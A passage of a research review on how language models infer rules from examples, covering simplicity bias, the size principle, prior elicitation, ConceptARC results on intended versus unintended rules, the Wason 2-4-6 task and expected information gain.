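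The proposals were also biased in form. In a run on unaltered data, 92% of them were simple comparisons, in which one thing is higher or greater than another, and none described an interaction between two factors. The researchers then had a second copy of the model review the accepted and rejected patterns every five rounds and suggest what to try next. This lowered the share of simple comparisons to 69% and raised the share of interactions to 2%. One of the two interactions proposed in the run with reviews passed the tests, and the version without reviews never proposed it.

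How far a system can rely on a language model's priors depends on the task. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that infers how simulated environments work. It could partly reconstruct some environments from the model's priors and a record of earlier attempts, but for others it also needed hints about their structure.

### Simple rules and needlessly complicated ones

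Some bias comes from neural networks themselves rather than from their training text. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions of this kind, nearly all of them complicated, but the ones the network was most likely to produce were all simple. This usually helps, because the patterns people care about tend to be simple too. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that it hurts when a simple shortcut fits the training data. Brightness in the tank fable is one such shortcut.

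Language models also learn simple concepts from a prompt more easily than complicated ones. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) gave models 20 examples of how to use a made-up word, "bnik". In one example, Alice has 3 of 10 apples, which does not count as "bnik" of them. The word's hidden meaning varied between tests. "Fewer than 5" takes one logical or arithmetical operator to express, and "between 5 and 10" takes three. As the number of operators rose from one to five, the accuracy of Qwen2-72B fell from 90% to 74%, and that of Gemma 2 9B from 83% to 66%. This shows that complicated concepts are harder to learn, but not that the models prefer a simple rule when a complicated one also fits the examples.

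Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested the preference directly. They showed GPT-4 strings of bits whose labels fitted two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits". On new strings where the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. Small networks that the researchers trained on sequences of symbols behaved similarly. When each symbol depended only on the one before it, the networks used only that one, although they had also learned to handle sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous three.

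Their explanation resembles the size principle but applies to families of rules, and it favors simpler families without a separate penalty for complexity. Suppose a simple family contains 10 rules, and a complex family contains 1,000, including the same 10. If both families start out equally plausible and each divides its weight evenly among its rules, a rule gets a tenth of the simple family's weight but a thousandth of the complex family's. If the only rule that fits the examples belongs to both families, the simple family becomes 100 times as plausible as the complex one.

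When models write out explanations, though, they often produce needlessly complicated ones. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, built small fictional worlds with made-up categories such as "wumpus". They hid some of the facts about each world and asked models for hypotheses to explain a list of observations. In an illustration with real animals, the given facts include that rats and squirrels are rodents, and the observations include that some rats and squirrels are mammals. The single rule "all rodents are mammals" explains these observations more simply than the two rules "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals".

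They scored a set of hypotheses *H* that explains everything against the intended set *H*\*:

quality = (average number of times the observations' proofs use a hypothesis in *H*) / (the same average for *H*\*)

In the illustration, the intended set has three hypotheses, each used three times. A wordier set has five, used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3. A set that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

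All the models tested were more than 80% accurate when there was a single hidden fact and one level of categories. With several hidden facts and deeper trees of categories, they often explained every observation but missed the simplest explanation. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than the older Llama 3 70B. They often came close to explaining every observation on the shallower trees, but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Typical mistakes were proposing a rule for each small category instead of one for the larger category, and repeating an observation as a hypothesis. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such problems raised the share of exactly right answers by 11 percentage points on the simplest trees but only 1.5 on the deepest.

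These results are compatible with a preference for simplicity. In the test with bits, the simple rule was easy to find. In the fictional worlds, the model had to find the parent that several categories shared, but it could still explain everything with a longer list if it missed this. The model may therefore propose a complicated rule because it failed to find a simpler one, not because it prefers complicated rules.

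A stronger preference for simplicity doesn't always help. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) trained models on artificial languages before giving them new ones to learn. Models first trained on mostly simple languages did no better than those first trained on mostly complex ones.

### Suspicious coincidences

If someone lists Austin, Dallas and Houston, people think of cities in Texas rather than cities in the United States, because three American cities chosen at random would be unlikely to all be in Texas. This is the size principle, which language models don't always follow.

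*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities. It asked the models whether a program that had produced the examples would also produce some other number or city, then checked which rule best matched the answers. People had already answered the questions about numbers, but not those about cities.

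When asked a plain question, most of the models did no better than answering at random or always answering "yes", and more examples didn't help them. In the number game, Llama 3 8B answered "yes" 85% of the time, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

The researchers then listed the properties of each number in the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With this list, GPT-4o matched people closely, and it behaved similarly when the prompt showed it how to reason about properties before answering. GPT-4o was almost always right when asked directly whether a number had a given property, but it didn't use that knowledge to answer the plain question. The other models improved less consistently.

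This supports having a model write down candidate rules before it makes predictions, and using a formula to compare the sizes of those rules. It is weaker evidence that models can find the right narrow rule unaided, because the researchers supplied the list of properties, which included every rule they were testing for.

The direction of the error also varies between models. Llama 3 8B accepted far too many numbers, while in the experiments by Bazigaran and Sohn, o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. A correction that helps one model by narrowing its guesses could make another model's guesses worse.

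### Recovering a model's expectations from its answers

Asking a model how plausible it finds a rule may not reveal the prior it actually uses. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, instead adapted a procedure that psychologists use with people. It works like a game of telephone, in which each answer produces the evidence for the next question. To find out what GPT-4 expects about how long men live, they proceeded as follows:

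1. They asked what age a random 20-year-old man might reach. In their illustration, the model answers 65.
2. They drew a random age between 1 and 65, as if they had met this man at some random point in his life. The draw gives 51.
3. They asked the same question about a 51-year-old. The model answers 78, so the next age is a random number between 1 and 78.
4. They repeated this for 12 rounds, in 100 separate chains, and collected the final answers.

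The starting age gradually stops mattering, and what remains is the model's own expectation. To see why, let *h* be an answer and *d* the evidence drawn from it. Suppose the model picks each answer at random in proportion to its posterior, *p*(*h* | *d*). If the answers in one round follow the prior *p*(*h*), the evidence drawn from them follows *p*(*d*), and the probability of a new answer *h*′ is

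the sum over all *d* of *p*(*h*′ | *d*) × *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*′)

Once the answers follow the prior, they continue to follow it, and under mild conditions the chains reach this state from any starting point.

GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for lifespans, film takings, lengths of poems and three other everyday quantities, though its answers often varied less. The overall pattern of answers differed most for the reigns of the Pharaohs. People overestimate how long these were, probably because they have modern lifespans in mind, and GPT-4 was closer to the truth. That accuracy is better for a historian, but it could make a model worse at guessing what an ordinary person means when they give examples of "long reigns".

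The method can also produce a prior that the model doesn't have. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips came up heads, asked it to predict the number in 100 flips, and used the answer to simulate the next 10. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 had a prior that coins are completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. If a model repeats the proportion it is given, answering 70 after 7 heads in 10, the number of heads changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10, then stays there. A chain that starts at 7 heads has a 70% chance of ending at 10, whatever the model's prior.

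One way to test whether a model has a real prior is to vary the starting value, since a real prior gives the same final distribution from any reasonable start. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins, while two Claude models passed and settled around 50% heads. All the models passed on lifespans.

The same loop could reveal a model's prior over rules. An experimenter would show the model four numbers, ask for the rule, draw four new numbers from that rule and ask again. The test of starting values would be essential here too, because a model that always gives its single best guess might answer "powers of two", receive more powers of two and never leave that rule.

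Repeated learning can also magnify a small bias. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which small neural networks learned the meanings of made-up quantity words from one another over 300 generations. The meanings were random at first, but a slight bias towards words like "at least five", which stay true as the quantity grows, eventually shaped the whole language. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites similar findings for language models. If a system favours certain rules and trains on examples generated from its own rules, its bias could grow in the same way.

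### Whose expectations the model carries

A model's expectations reflect what people have written, and people write much more about some people and places than others. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the 500 cities for their test mainly by how often the names appear on the web. Even after they added some African cities by hand, the list had 178 cities in North America and 116 in Europe, but only 111 in Asia, where more than half of the world's people live, and 59 in Africa. One of their 18 rules was "cities with NFL teams", a category more familiar in Texas, where some of the researchers work, than in Lagos. This is evidence about web text and one choice of rules, and it doesn't measure the effect on a model's proposals. To measure that, researchers could ask people in several countries to write down a concept and give examples of it, then compare how often the model finds the concept in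 each country.

Training after the initial stage changes these expectations again. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions with no certain answer, such as how strong an athlete is after a few wins and losses. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3 8B put too much probability on arbitrary values, such as multiples of ten. The researchers then trained it on more than 10,000 scenarios, with probabilities calculated by a program for each one. Its answers moved closer to the calculated probabilities on new kinds of scenario, and closer to people's judgements about sports. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, made larger errors than Llama had made even before this training, so general ability was no substitute for it. But a language model also wrote the scenarios and the programs, so the training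 passes on that model's assumptions.

Post-training probably helps most with tasks like those it covers. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that an instruction-tuned model did better on tasks closer to those in its tuning data. Replacing meaningful field names such as "Premise" with generic ones such as "Input 1" also hurt performance, with or without instruction tuning. The names seem to affect which of its expectations a model uses, so a person who labels two groups "A" and "B" may get quite different rules from someone who labels the same groups "fake" and "real".

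### Telling a useful bias from a wrong one

Every learner needs a bias. Without one, a learner in the number game could not generalize to new numbers. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a child's expectations about language as broad enough to allow any language but narrow enough to make learning one possible. A language model that proposes rules needs a similar balance, and several measurements could show that a particular bias upsets it.

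One way to check for bias is to compare the hypotheses the model ranks first with the concepts people had in mind. Many people would each write down a concept and show the model only examples of it. If the model's first choice is the shortest fitting rule 90% of the time, but people meant that rule only 60% of the time, its preference for simplicity is too strong for those people. The comparison should be separate for each group of people, because the same preference might suit schoolchildren but not radiologists.

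Another test is to count how many examples it takes for the model to switch from the rule it initially favours to the opposite rule. Suppose its initial odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the expected rule, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Each correctly labelled example then shifts the odds towards the opposite rule by a factor of 9, so four should be enough. If the model still hasn't proposed the opposite rule after 30 clear examples, either its initial odds were absurdly high or it isn't using the examples properly. The reversed labels in the study by Liu and colleagues were a weak test of this kind, because on most of those tasks even the best rules were wrong about a third of the time.

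When the system gets a concept wrong, adding the correct rule to the list of proposals by hand shows where the bias is. If that rule gets the highest score, the error came from the proposer, which failed to generate it. If a wrong rule still scores higher, the error came from the scoring, for example from a prior that penalises long descriptions too heavily.

A test for bias towards one form of rule should include many forms. *Searching for What Matters* hides seven kinds of pattern in its tables, including thresholds, non-monotonic effects, and effects limited to part of the population. Scoring each kind separately would reveal a model that finds nearly all the thresholds but misses the rest, which a single average could hide. A model that mostly proposes "X is higher than Y" might well fail this way.

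## Whether the stated rule is the one people meant

High scores on ARC don't show whether a model found the rule a puzzle's designer meant. ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, lets researchers check this because its designers recorded the concept behind each puzzle.

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different", and wrote ten varied tasks for each by hand. For sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape in one task, keep the lines that share an orientation in another, and compare two halves of a grid in a third, copying both if they are identical. Each task has three test grids, for 480 items in total. With three guesses per item, people solved between 83% and 97% of the items for each concept, while GPT-4 solved at most 33% for any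 concept.

### Asking for an answer and a rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 items to three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). In the main version, the models received each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, one digit per colour, and had to return both the finished grid and a rule in English. The human data came from the 2023 experiment, whose participants saw coloured pictures and described their rule after each correct answer.

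The researchers read the rules and sorted them into three classes:

- A *correct-intended* rule fits the examples and expresses the designers' concept.
- A *correct-unintended* rule fits the examples but relies on something else.
- An *incorrect* rule does not fit the examples.

One annotator classified each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed any disagreement. To check reliability, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The classes are therefore reasonably reliable, but a gap of a few points between two solvers is weak evidence of a real difference.

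A stated rule is informative only if it describes what the model did. The team therefore also checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, whether or not the grid was correct. With text input, the two matched in 92% to 98% of answers, depending on the model. The rules are therefore good descriptions of the answers, though this doesn't prove that the models used them to work out the grids.

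### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one task, each example shows several coloured objects, and the finished grid leaves out the top and bottom ones. A human participant and Claude both stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects from smallest to largest, break ties in favour of the lower colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example because the top and bottom objects happened to come first in that order, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, so swapping two of them would leave the picture unchanged but could change which objects Gemini's rule removes. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

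An unintended rule can also succeed. In another task, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude got it right by finding the numbers that occur least often and returning the second smallest. In a third task, the intended concept was the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This probably worked because the upper shapes hide part of the bottom one. The rule would have worked on every test grid in the task, so the score could not have shown that it differed from the intended concept.

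### How often the rules were unintended

The table covers the runs with text input, a medium reasoning setting and access to Python. The last four columns divide up each solver's correct answers, in percent.

| Solver | Items correct (%) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
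| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People (first guess) | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini were based on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

Of o3's wrong grids, 52% came with a rule that fitted all the examples but was not the intended one. Combining the right and wrong answers shows how well each kind of rule worked on the test grids.

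| Model | Stated the intended rule (% of all items) | Right grid when it did (%) | Right grid with an unintended rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 96 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 95 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 77 | 36 |

When o3 and Gemini stated a rule that fitted the ConceptARC examples but missed the intended concept, the rule gave the right answer only a little more than half the time. On ARC, Wang and colleagues had found that programs that reproduced all the examples almost always solved the test grid. ConceptARC's puzzles are simpler, so more unintended rules may fit their examples.

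Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3, although it got 20 percentage points fewer grids right. Some of its wrong answers were only formatting errors. The accuracy scores don't show that the two models would have been about equally useful in a system where a model proposes rules and a program applies them.

When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the items three times, a model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs only about 55% of the time, so collecting several attempts helps. Across its text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the items. At least one of the three models stated it for 95%, and at least one person did for 99%. This is encouraging for a system that shows a person several candidates, although somebody still has to recognise the right one.

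### Better rules than answers on pictures

The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw pictures instead of digits. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, though it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items. Claude got 6.9% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 14.4% of the items, and Gemini got 5.8% and stated the rule for 23.5%. The annotators found signs of misperception, such as a grid of the wrong size or an object one cell out of place, in 49% to 77% of the answers they could assess.

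Accuracy thus overstates the models' grasp of the concepts when they read digits and understates it when they look at pictures. A model that fails to draw the answer may still be useful for proposing rules if another program can read the picture and apply them.

### Objections to the comparison

The main comparison is uneven because people saw pictures and the models saw digits. People who had to work from rows of digits might also notice that the shapes to remove have low numbers. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on this same digit format show humanlike abstraction. The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish that people would do better under equal conditions.

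Averaged over the 16 concepts, 29.8% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended when the models read digits, and 27.0% when they saw pictures. Reading digits therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a model that misreads a picture can produce a rule that looks like a shortcut.

Missing human rules are a more serious weakness. For nearly 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those answers out raises the human figure from 7% to 8.9%. If all of their rules had been unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many were probably just badly written, but the difference between people and o3 depends heavily on how these rules are counted. The 2023 experiment also collected no rules from people who answered wrongly,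 so it is unknown whether their errors came from unintended rules as often as o3's did. Beger and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and leave them to future studies.

The annotators may also have known whether a person or a model wrote the rule they were reading. Human descriptions often began with remarks about the Copy button in the experiment's interface, and such remarks would not appear in a model's description.

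Finally, the models are old, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The researchers are right, though, to answer that the difference between a good score and a real grasp of the concept matters for any model.

### Evidence from newer models

High scores roughly limit how often models can be using unintended rules. The best models now solve 98.5% of ARC-AGI-1. If their unintended rules failed on 45% of test grids, as o3's did, those rules could account for at most about 3% of the puzzles, because a larger share would push the failure rate above 1.5%. The share could be higher if newer models' unintended rules fail less often, or if a second attempt succeeds where an unintended rule failed.

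In a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle the same. Accuracy on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77–81% to 63–67%, and on ARC-AGI-2 from about 23% to 13–17%. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the digits and may have been using numerical shortcuts. The model may also read rows of punctuation less accurately. The experiment scored only the answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

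Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. The extra grids make it harder for an unintended rule to succeed by luck. The best of the open models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

The model may have had the right rule for more than 23% of the tasks, because a solver that knew the rule but got one grid in ten wrong on average would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Still, a further experiment suggests that incomplete rules were part of the problem. A small network solved all ten grids for 2% of the tasks when trained on three examples per task, and for 58% when trained on 24. People had checked by hand that three examples were enough to infer each rule.

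Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal representations of Qwen3.5-27B. They tested how often two tasks with the same label were represented more similarly than two tasks with different labels, where chance is 50%. In the layer where the grouping was strongest, the figure was 73.4% when the labels were operations, such as recolouring or moving objects, but only 64.5% when they were the designers' concepts. The model may therefore group the puzzles differently from their designers, although this doesn't show that it uses these groupings to solve them.

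A related failure in interactive games is winning a level without learning how the game works. This was common in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, where models from 2026 had to work out the rules of games without instructions. In an example from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 correctly recognised mirrored motion and won the first level. In the second level, it noticed a new movable axis, but abandoned this correct idea and tried to "punch holes" in objects.

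### Logical rules

A rule's wording is easier to check when a program can run the rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used the "wudsy" experiment that Ellis had used, with each shape described in words. Thirty-four of the experiment's rules are *propositional*, such as "circle or blue". The other 78, such as "same colour as another object", refer to the other shapes in the group and need *first-order logic*, which can express "some", "every" and "the only".

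After each group of shapes, GPT-4 had to state its current rule and label the next group. The researchers translated its rules into Python with GPT-3.5's help and checked the translations by hand. They counted a final rule as equivalent to the true one if it reproduced every label in the list, which had about 75 labels on average. For comparison, they used the same Bayesian program learner as Ellis, which searches through a logical language.

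| Measure (%) | GPT-4 | Bayesian learner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional: correct labels in the last quarter | 93.4 | 99.4 | 93.2 |
| Propositional: final rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1 | 82.4 | not measured |
| First-order: correct labels in the last quarter | 68.7 | 88.1 | 79.2 |
| First-order: final rule equivalent to the true one | 0.0 | 22.7 | not measured |

On propositional rules, GPT-4 labelled shapes as well as people did, but fewer than half of its final rules were equivalent to the true ones. Its labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time, so it was not using a better rule than the one it stated. Its rules mostly combined features of the shapes it had seen. When the true rule was "the unique blue object", for example, GPT-4 proposed small blue rectangles or triangles, a rule that accounted for 82% of the labels. In the sample of first-order tasks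 that the researchers checked in full, only 4.4% of its rules used first-order logic, and none of those was right.

The comparison gives the Bayesian learner an advantage, because its language included the logical operations the rules needed. GPT-4 could have expressed the same rules in English, but the prompt did not suggest comparing one shape with another. Asking for a rule may also have lowered GPT-4's accuracy on first-order tasks, which was 73.7% when it only labelled the shapes.

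Nobody knows how people would do on the equivalence test. The original experiment asked participants to describe their rules, but their descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules they seemed to follow. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also combine features when the true rule involves comparisons. If so, GPT-4's clumsy rules could be closer to human thinking than the Bayesian learner's neat ones.

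The study's best match with human judgements came from a different model, Google's Gemma 7B, which the researchers fine-tuned on people's answers. Its predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in answers to new lists of shapes. It also matched people well on 20 rules left out of its training, but those rules shared components with the ones it was trained on. On "majority colour", which needs a new kind of comparison, it accounted for almost none of the variation, and for only 22% after extra training on the minority version. The researchers never asked Gemma to state a rule, so its success doesn't conflict with GPT-4's failure.

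### From unnamed categories to unintended rules

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) measured a more basic difficulty in earlier models, using a benchmark called AmbiBench. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions an animal and an outdoor place, and either could be the reason it is labelled X. A second labelled sentence shows which feature it is if it changes exactly one of them, which happens half the time. After five labelled sentences, the chance that both explanations still fit is therefore about 6%.

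Across 20 sentences, the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, identified the intended feature more reliably than the human participants, though both fell well short of an ideal learner. The participants may have been tired or distracted. Models of similar size that weren't trained on human feedback did much worse. Fine-tuning one of these on only 272 ambiguous examples closed the gap, even for features absent from the training examples. Fine-tuning on similar examples without the ambiguity didn't help, so the improvement seems to come from practice with ambiguity itself.

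But a model could label well and still fail to name the category. When Tamkin and colleagues asked models to name it after the 20 sentences, the best ones sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four features.

In another, more practical task, the model saw two example commands that created storage for people with Japanese names, both using a data centre in Japan. It then had to write the command for someone with a name like Margaret Richards. Sometimes it kept the Japanese location, and sometimes it chose another, as if the name determined the place. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user could easily overlook the changed location in a long command.

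Since then, models have become much better at stating the rules behind their answers. GPT-4's rules matched its labels on the wudsy task, and the reasoning models' rules matched their grids on ConceptARC. But a rule can describe a model's answers accurately and still not be the one the person meant. AmbiBench could reveal little of this problem because it offered only two explanations, one of which was always right.

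### Three different tests

Researchers test these systems in three ways that readers often confuse:

- A test of *right outputs* asks whether the system gives correct answers on new cases.
- A test of *human-like outputs* asks whether it gives the answers people give, including their mistakes.
- A test of the *intended rule* asks whether the rule it states is the one the person had in mind.

A model that gives the correct labels doesn't necessarily predict people's answers well. When Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in them. When they fine-tuned it on the correct labels instead, it got 92.7% of the labels right in the last quarter but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers.

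Human-like answers can also reflect the wrong rule. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 220 people online and found that many of them made identical mistakes. In one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people drew the correct grid on their first attempt, but more drew one of three wrong grids.

A stated rule can match the intended one by covering the same objects or, more strictly, by expressing the same concept. Loo and colleagues used the looser test. Their experiment had only three shapes, so GPT-4's "triangle or rectangle" counted as a match for "not circle". The ConceptARC annotators looked for the same concept and might have rejected that answer, since a star fits "not circle" but not "triangle or rectangle". The looser test requires less judgement and is enough if no other shape will ever appear.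 If the person might later want to sort stars, the system needs to have found "not circle".

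## Choosing tests and questions that tell the candidates apart

A new case can help a learner choose between candidate rules only if the rules give different answers for it. Suppose someone gives the single example 16, and the learner's candidates are "powers of two", "square numbers", "even numbers" and "15 to 25", equally weighted. If the learner asks whether 36 belongs, either answer will eliminate two rules. If it asks about 51, all four rules predict "no", so a "no" will eliminate none of them.

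*Expected information gain* measures this difference. The learner's uncertainty, in bits, is

the sum over all rules of *p* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

where *p* is a rule's weight. Four rules with equal weights give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and a single rule gives 0. The expected gain from a question is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer.

| Number asked about | Rules that include it | Average uncertainty afterwards | Expected gain |
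|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | "square numbers", "even numbers" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 | "square numbers" | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 51 | none | 2 bits | 0 |

The number 9 has a one in four chance of getting a "yes", which leaves one rule, and a three in four chance of getting a "no", which leaves three rules and 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

The score of zero for 51 can be badly misleading. If the person meant "numbers above 10", they would answer "yes", which would refute all four rules and show that the list was incomplete. The formula leaves out this possibility because it takes its predictions only from the listed rules. For the same reason, every question scores zero once only one rule is left, even if that rule is wrong.

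One remedy is to reserve some weight for "a rule that isn't on the list". Suppose this gets 10%, and that such a rule is equally likely to include or exclude any given number. The question about 36 should then yield 0.90 bits of information on average, and the question about 51 should yield 0.19. The learner would still begin with questions that divide its list, then ask a few that check the whole list. Each answer to those later questions that matched the listed rules' shared prediction would roughly halve the reserved weight. The even chance is a crude assumption, though, because many natural rules exclude most numbers.

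Mistaken answers also reduce the information gain. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, the question about 36 in the original example provides only 0.53 bits, so the learner needs about twice as many questions.

### Experiments in Zendo and questions in a shop

Piriyakulkij and colleagues use expected information gain to choose experiments in Zendo, the game with coloured blocks. Because there are infinitely many rules and scenes, the system calculates the gain only over the different rules in its current pool, and compares only the scenes that a language model suggests. It can therefore miss a useful experiment if the rules in the pool all predict the same result, or if the language model never suggests it.

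Like the human participants, the system ran seven experiments and then judged eight new scenes. People judged scenes that broke the rule more accurately than scenes that followed it. The system showed the same pattern, but a language model on its own did not. The system also matched people's answers better than a Bayesian learner that other researchers had designed for this game. These comparisons measure how closely whole systems match people, so they don't show how much the choice of experiments helped.

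A second experiment applied the method to a shopping assistant that works out which product a customer wants. Python code can't easily check whether a shampoo fits a customer's answer, so a language model estimates how likely each answer would be if the customer wanted a given product. The assistant then updates the weights of all the products and picks the next question by expected information gain.

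The assistant asked more informative questions than the same kind of model did with ordinary prompts or with ReAct, a method that has the model reason before it acts. It was also more likely to find the right product. The second result is better evidence that the method helps, because the assistant chose its questions to maximise information gain, so they should score well on informativeness. An earlier version, described in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023), also did better than unaided models while asking fewer questions.

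When a customer is equally likely to want any of a shop's 64 products, questions that halve the list each time find the right one in six steps, while asking about one product at a time takes about 32 on average. But the experiment assumed a fixed list that contained the customer's product. Nobody has a list of all the rules a person might mean, so we can learn little from the result about what happens when the right rule is missing.

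### Tests that cannot refute a narrow rule

People often test a rule by trying cases that fit it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them ask whether other groups of three numbers did too. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but most people thought of something narrower, such as "increasing by 2", and proposed groups such as 6, 8, 10. The answer was always "yes", so they became confident in the wrong rule.

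According to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it. A *positive test* tries a case that fits the participant's current guess at the rule, and a *negative test* tries one that does not. Participants who were right first time averaged 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

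Wason called the habit a bias towards confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987) replied in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that positive tests can also refute a hypothesis, depending on how it differs from the true rule. The table shows what would refute "increasing by 2" in three versions of the game.

| Hidden rule | What is wrong with "increasing by 2" | Tests that can refute it |
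|---|---|---|
| "Increasing" | Too narrow | Only negative tests, such as 2, 4, 7 (answer "yes") |
| "Consecutive even numbers" | Too broad | Only positive tests, such as 1, 3, 5 (answer "no") |
| "Three even numbers" | Overlaps with the truth | Positive tests such as 1, 3, 5 ("no") or negative tests such as 4, 6, 2 ("yes") |

In Wason's game, every group that fits the rule "increases by 2" also fits the rule "increases", so no positive test can get a "no". A negative test can be useless too. The group 6, 4, 2 breaks both rules, so the answer is "no" whichever rule is right.

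Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is often a good strategy in realistic conditions. Suppose a filter selects 100 of 10,000 reviews, including 20 by mistake, and misses another 20 that it should have selected. Checking a selected review reveals a mistake one time in five, compared with only about one time in 500 for a rejected review.

A learner with several candidates can choose tests by their expected gain, without a general policy on positive and negative tests. If the candidates are "increasing by 2" and "increasing", the group 8, 10, 12 fits both and has an expected gain of zero, while 2, 4, 7 fits only "increasing" and has a positive one. People go wrong in Wason's game because they consider only one rule, or several that are all too narrow.

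### How language models test their own rules

Jhaveri and colleagues played a version of this game with language models. Each game started with a group of three numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the rule and proposed a new group. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran 80 games for each of the eleven resulting set-ups.

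All eleven used more positive tests than negative ones. With an ordinary prompt, they stated the hidden rule at some point in between 6% and 73% of the games. The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people:

- "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one property of the last group it tried and build a new group with the opposite property.
- "Dual goal" asks for two rules, one for groups called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. Klayman and Ha describe a similar experiment in which people made even fewer negative tests but succeeded more often. They tested each rule with cases that should fit it, and a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule.

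The paper reports that the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Its detailed results show that these figures are for the six set-ups with reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of games in which the models found the rule.

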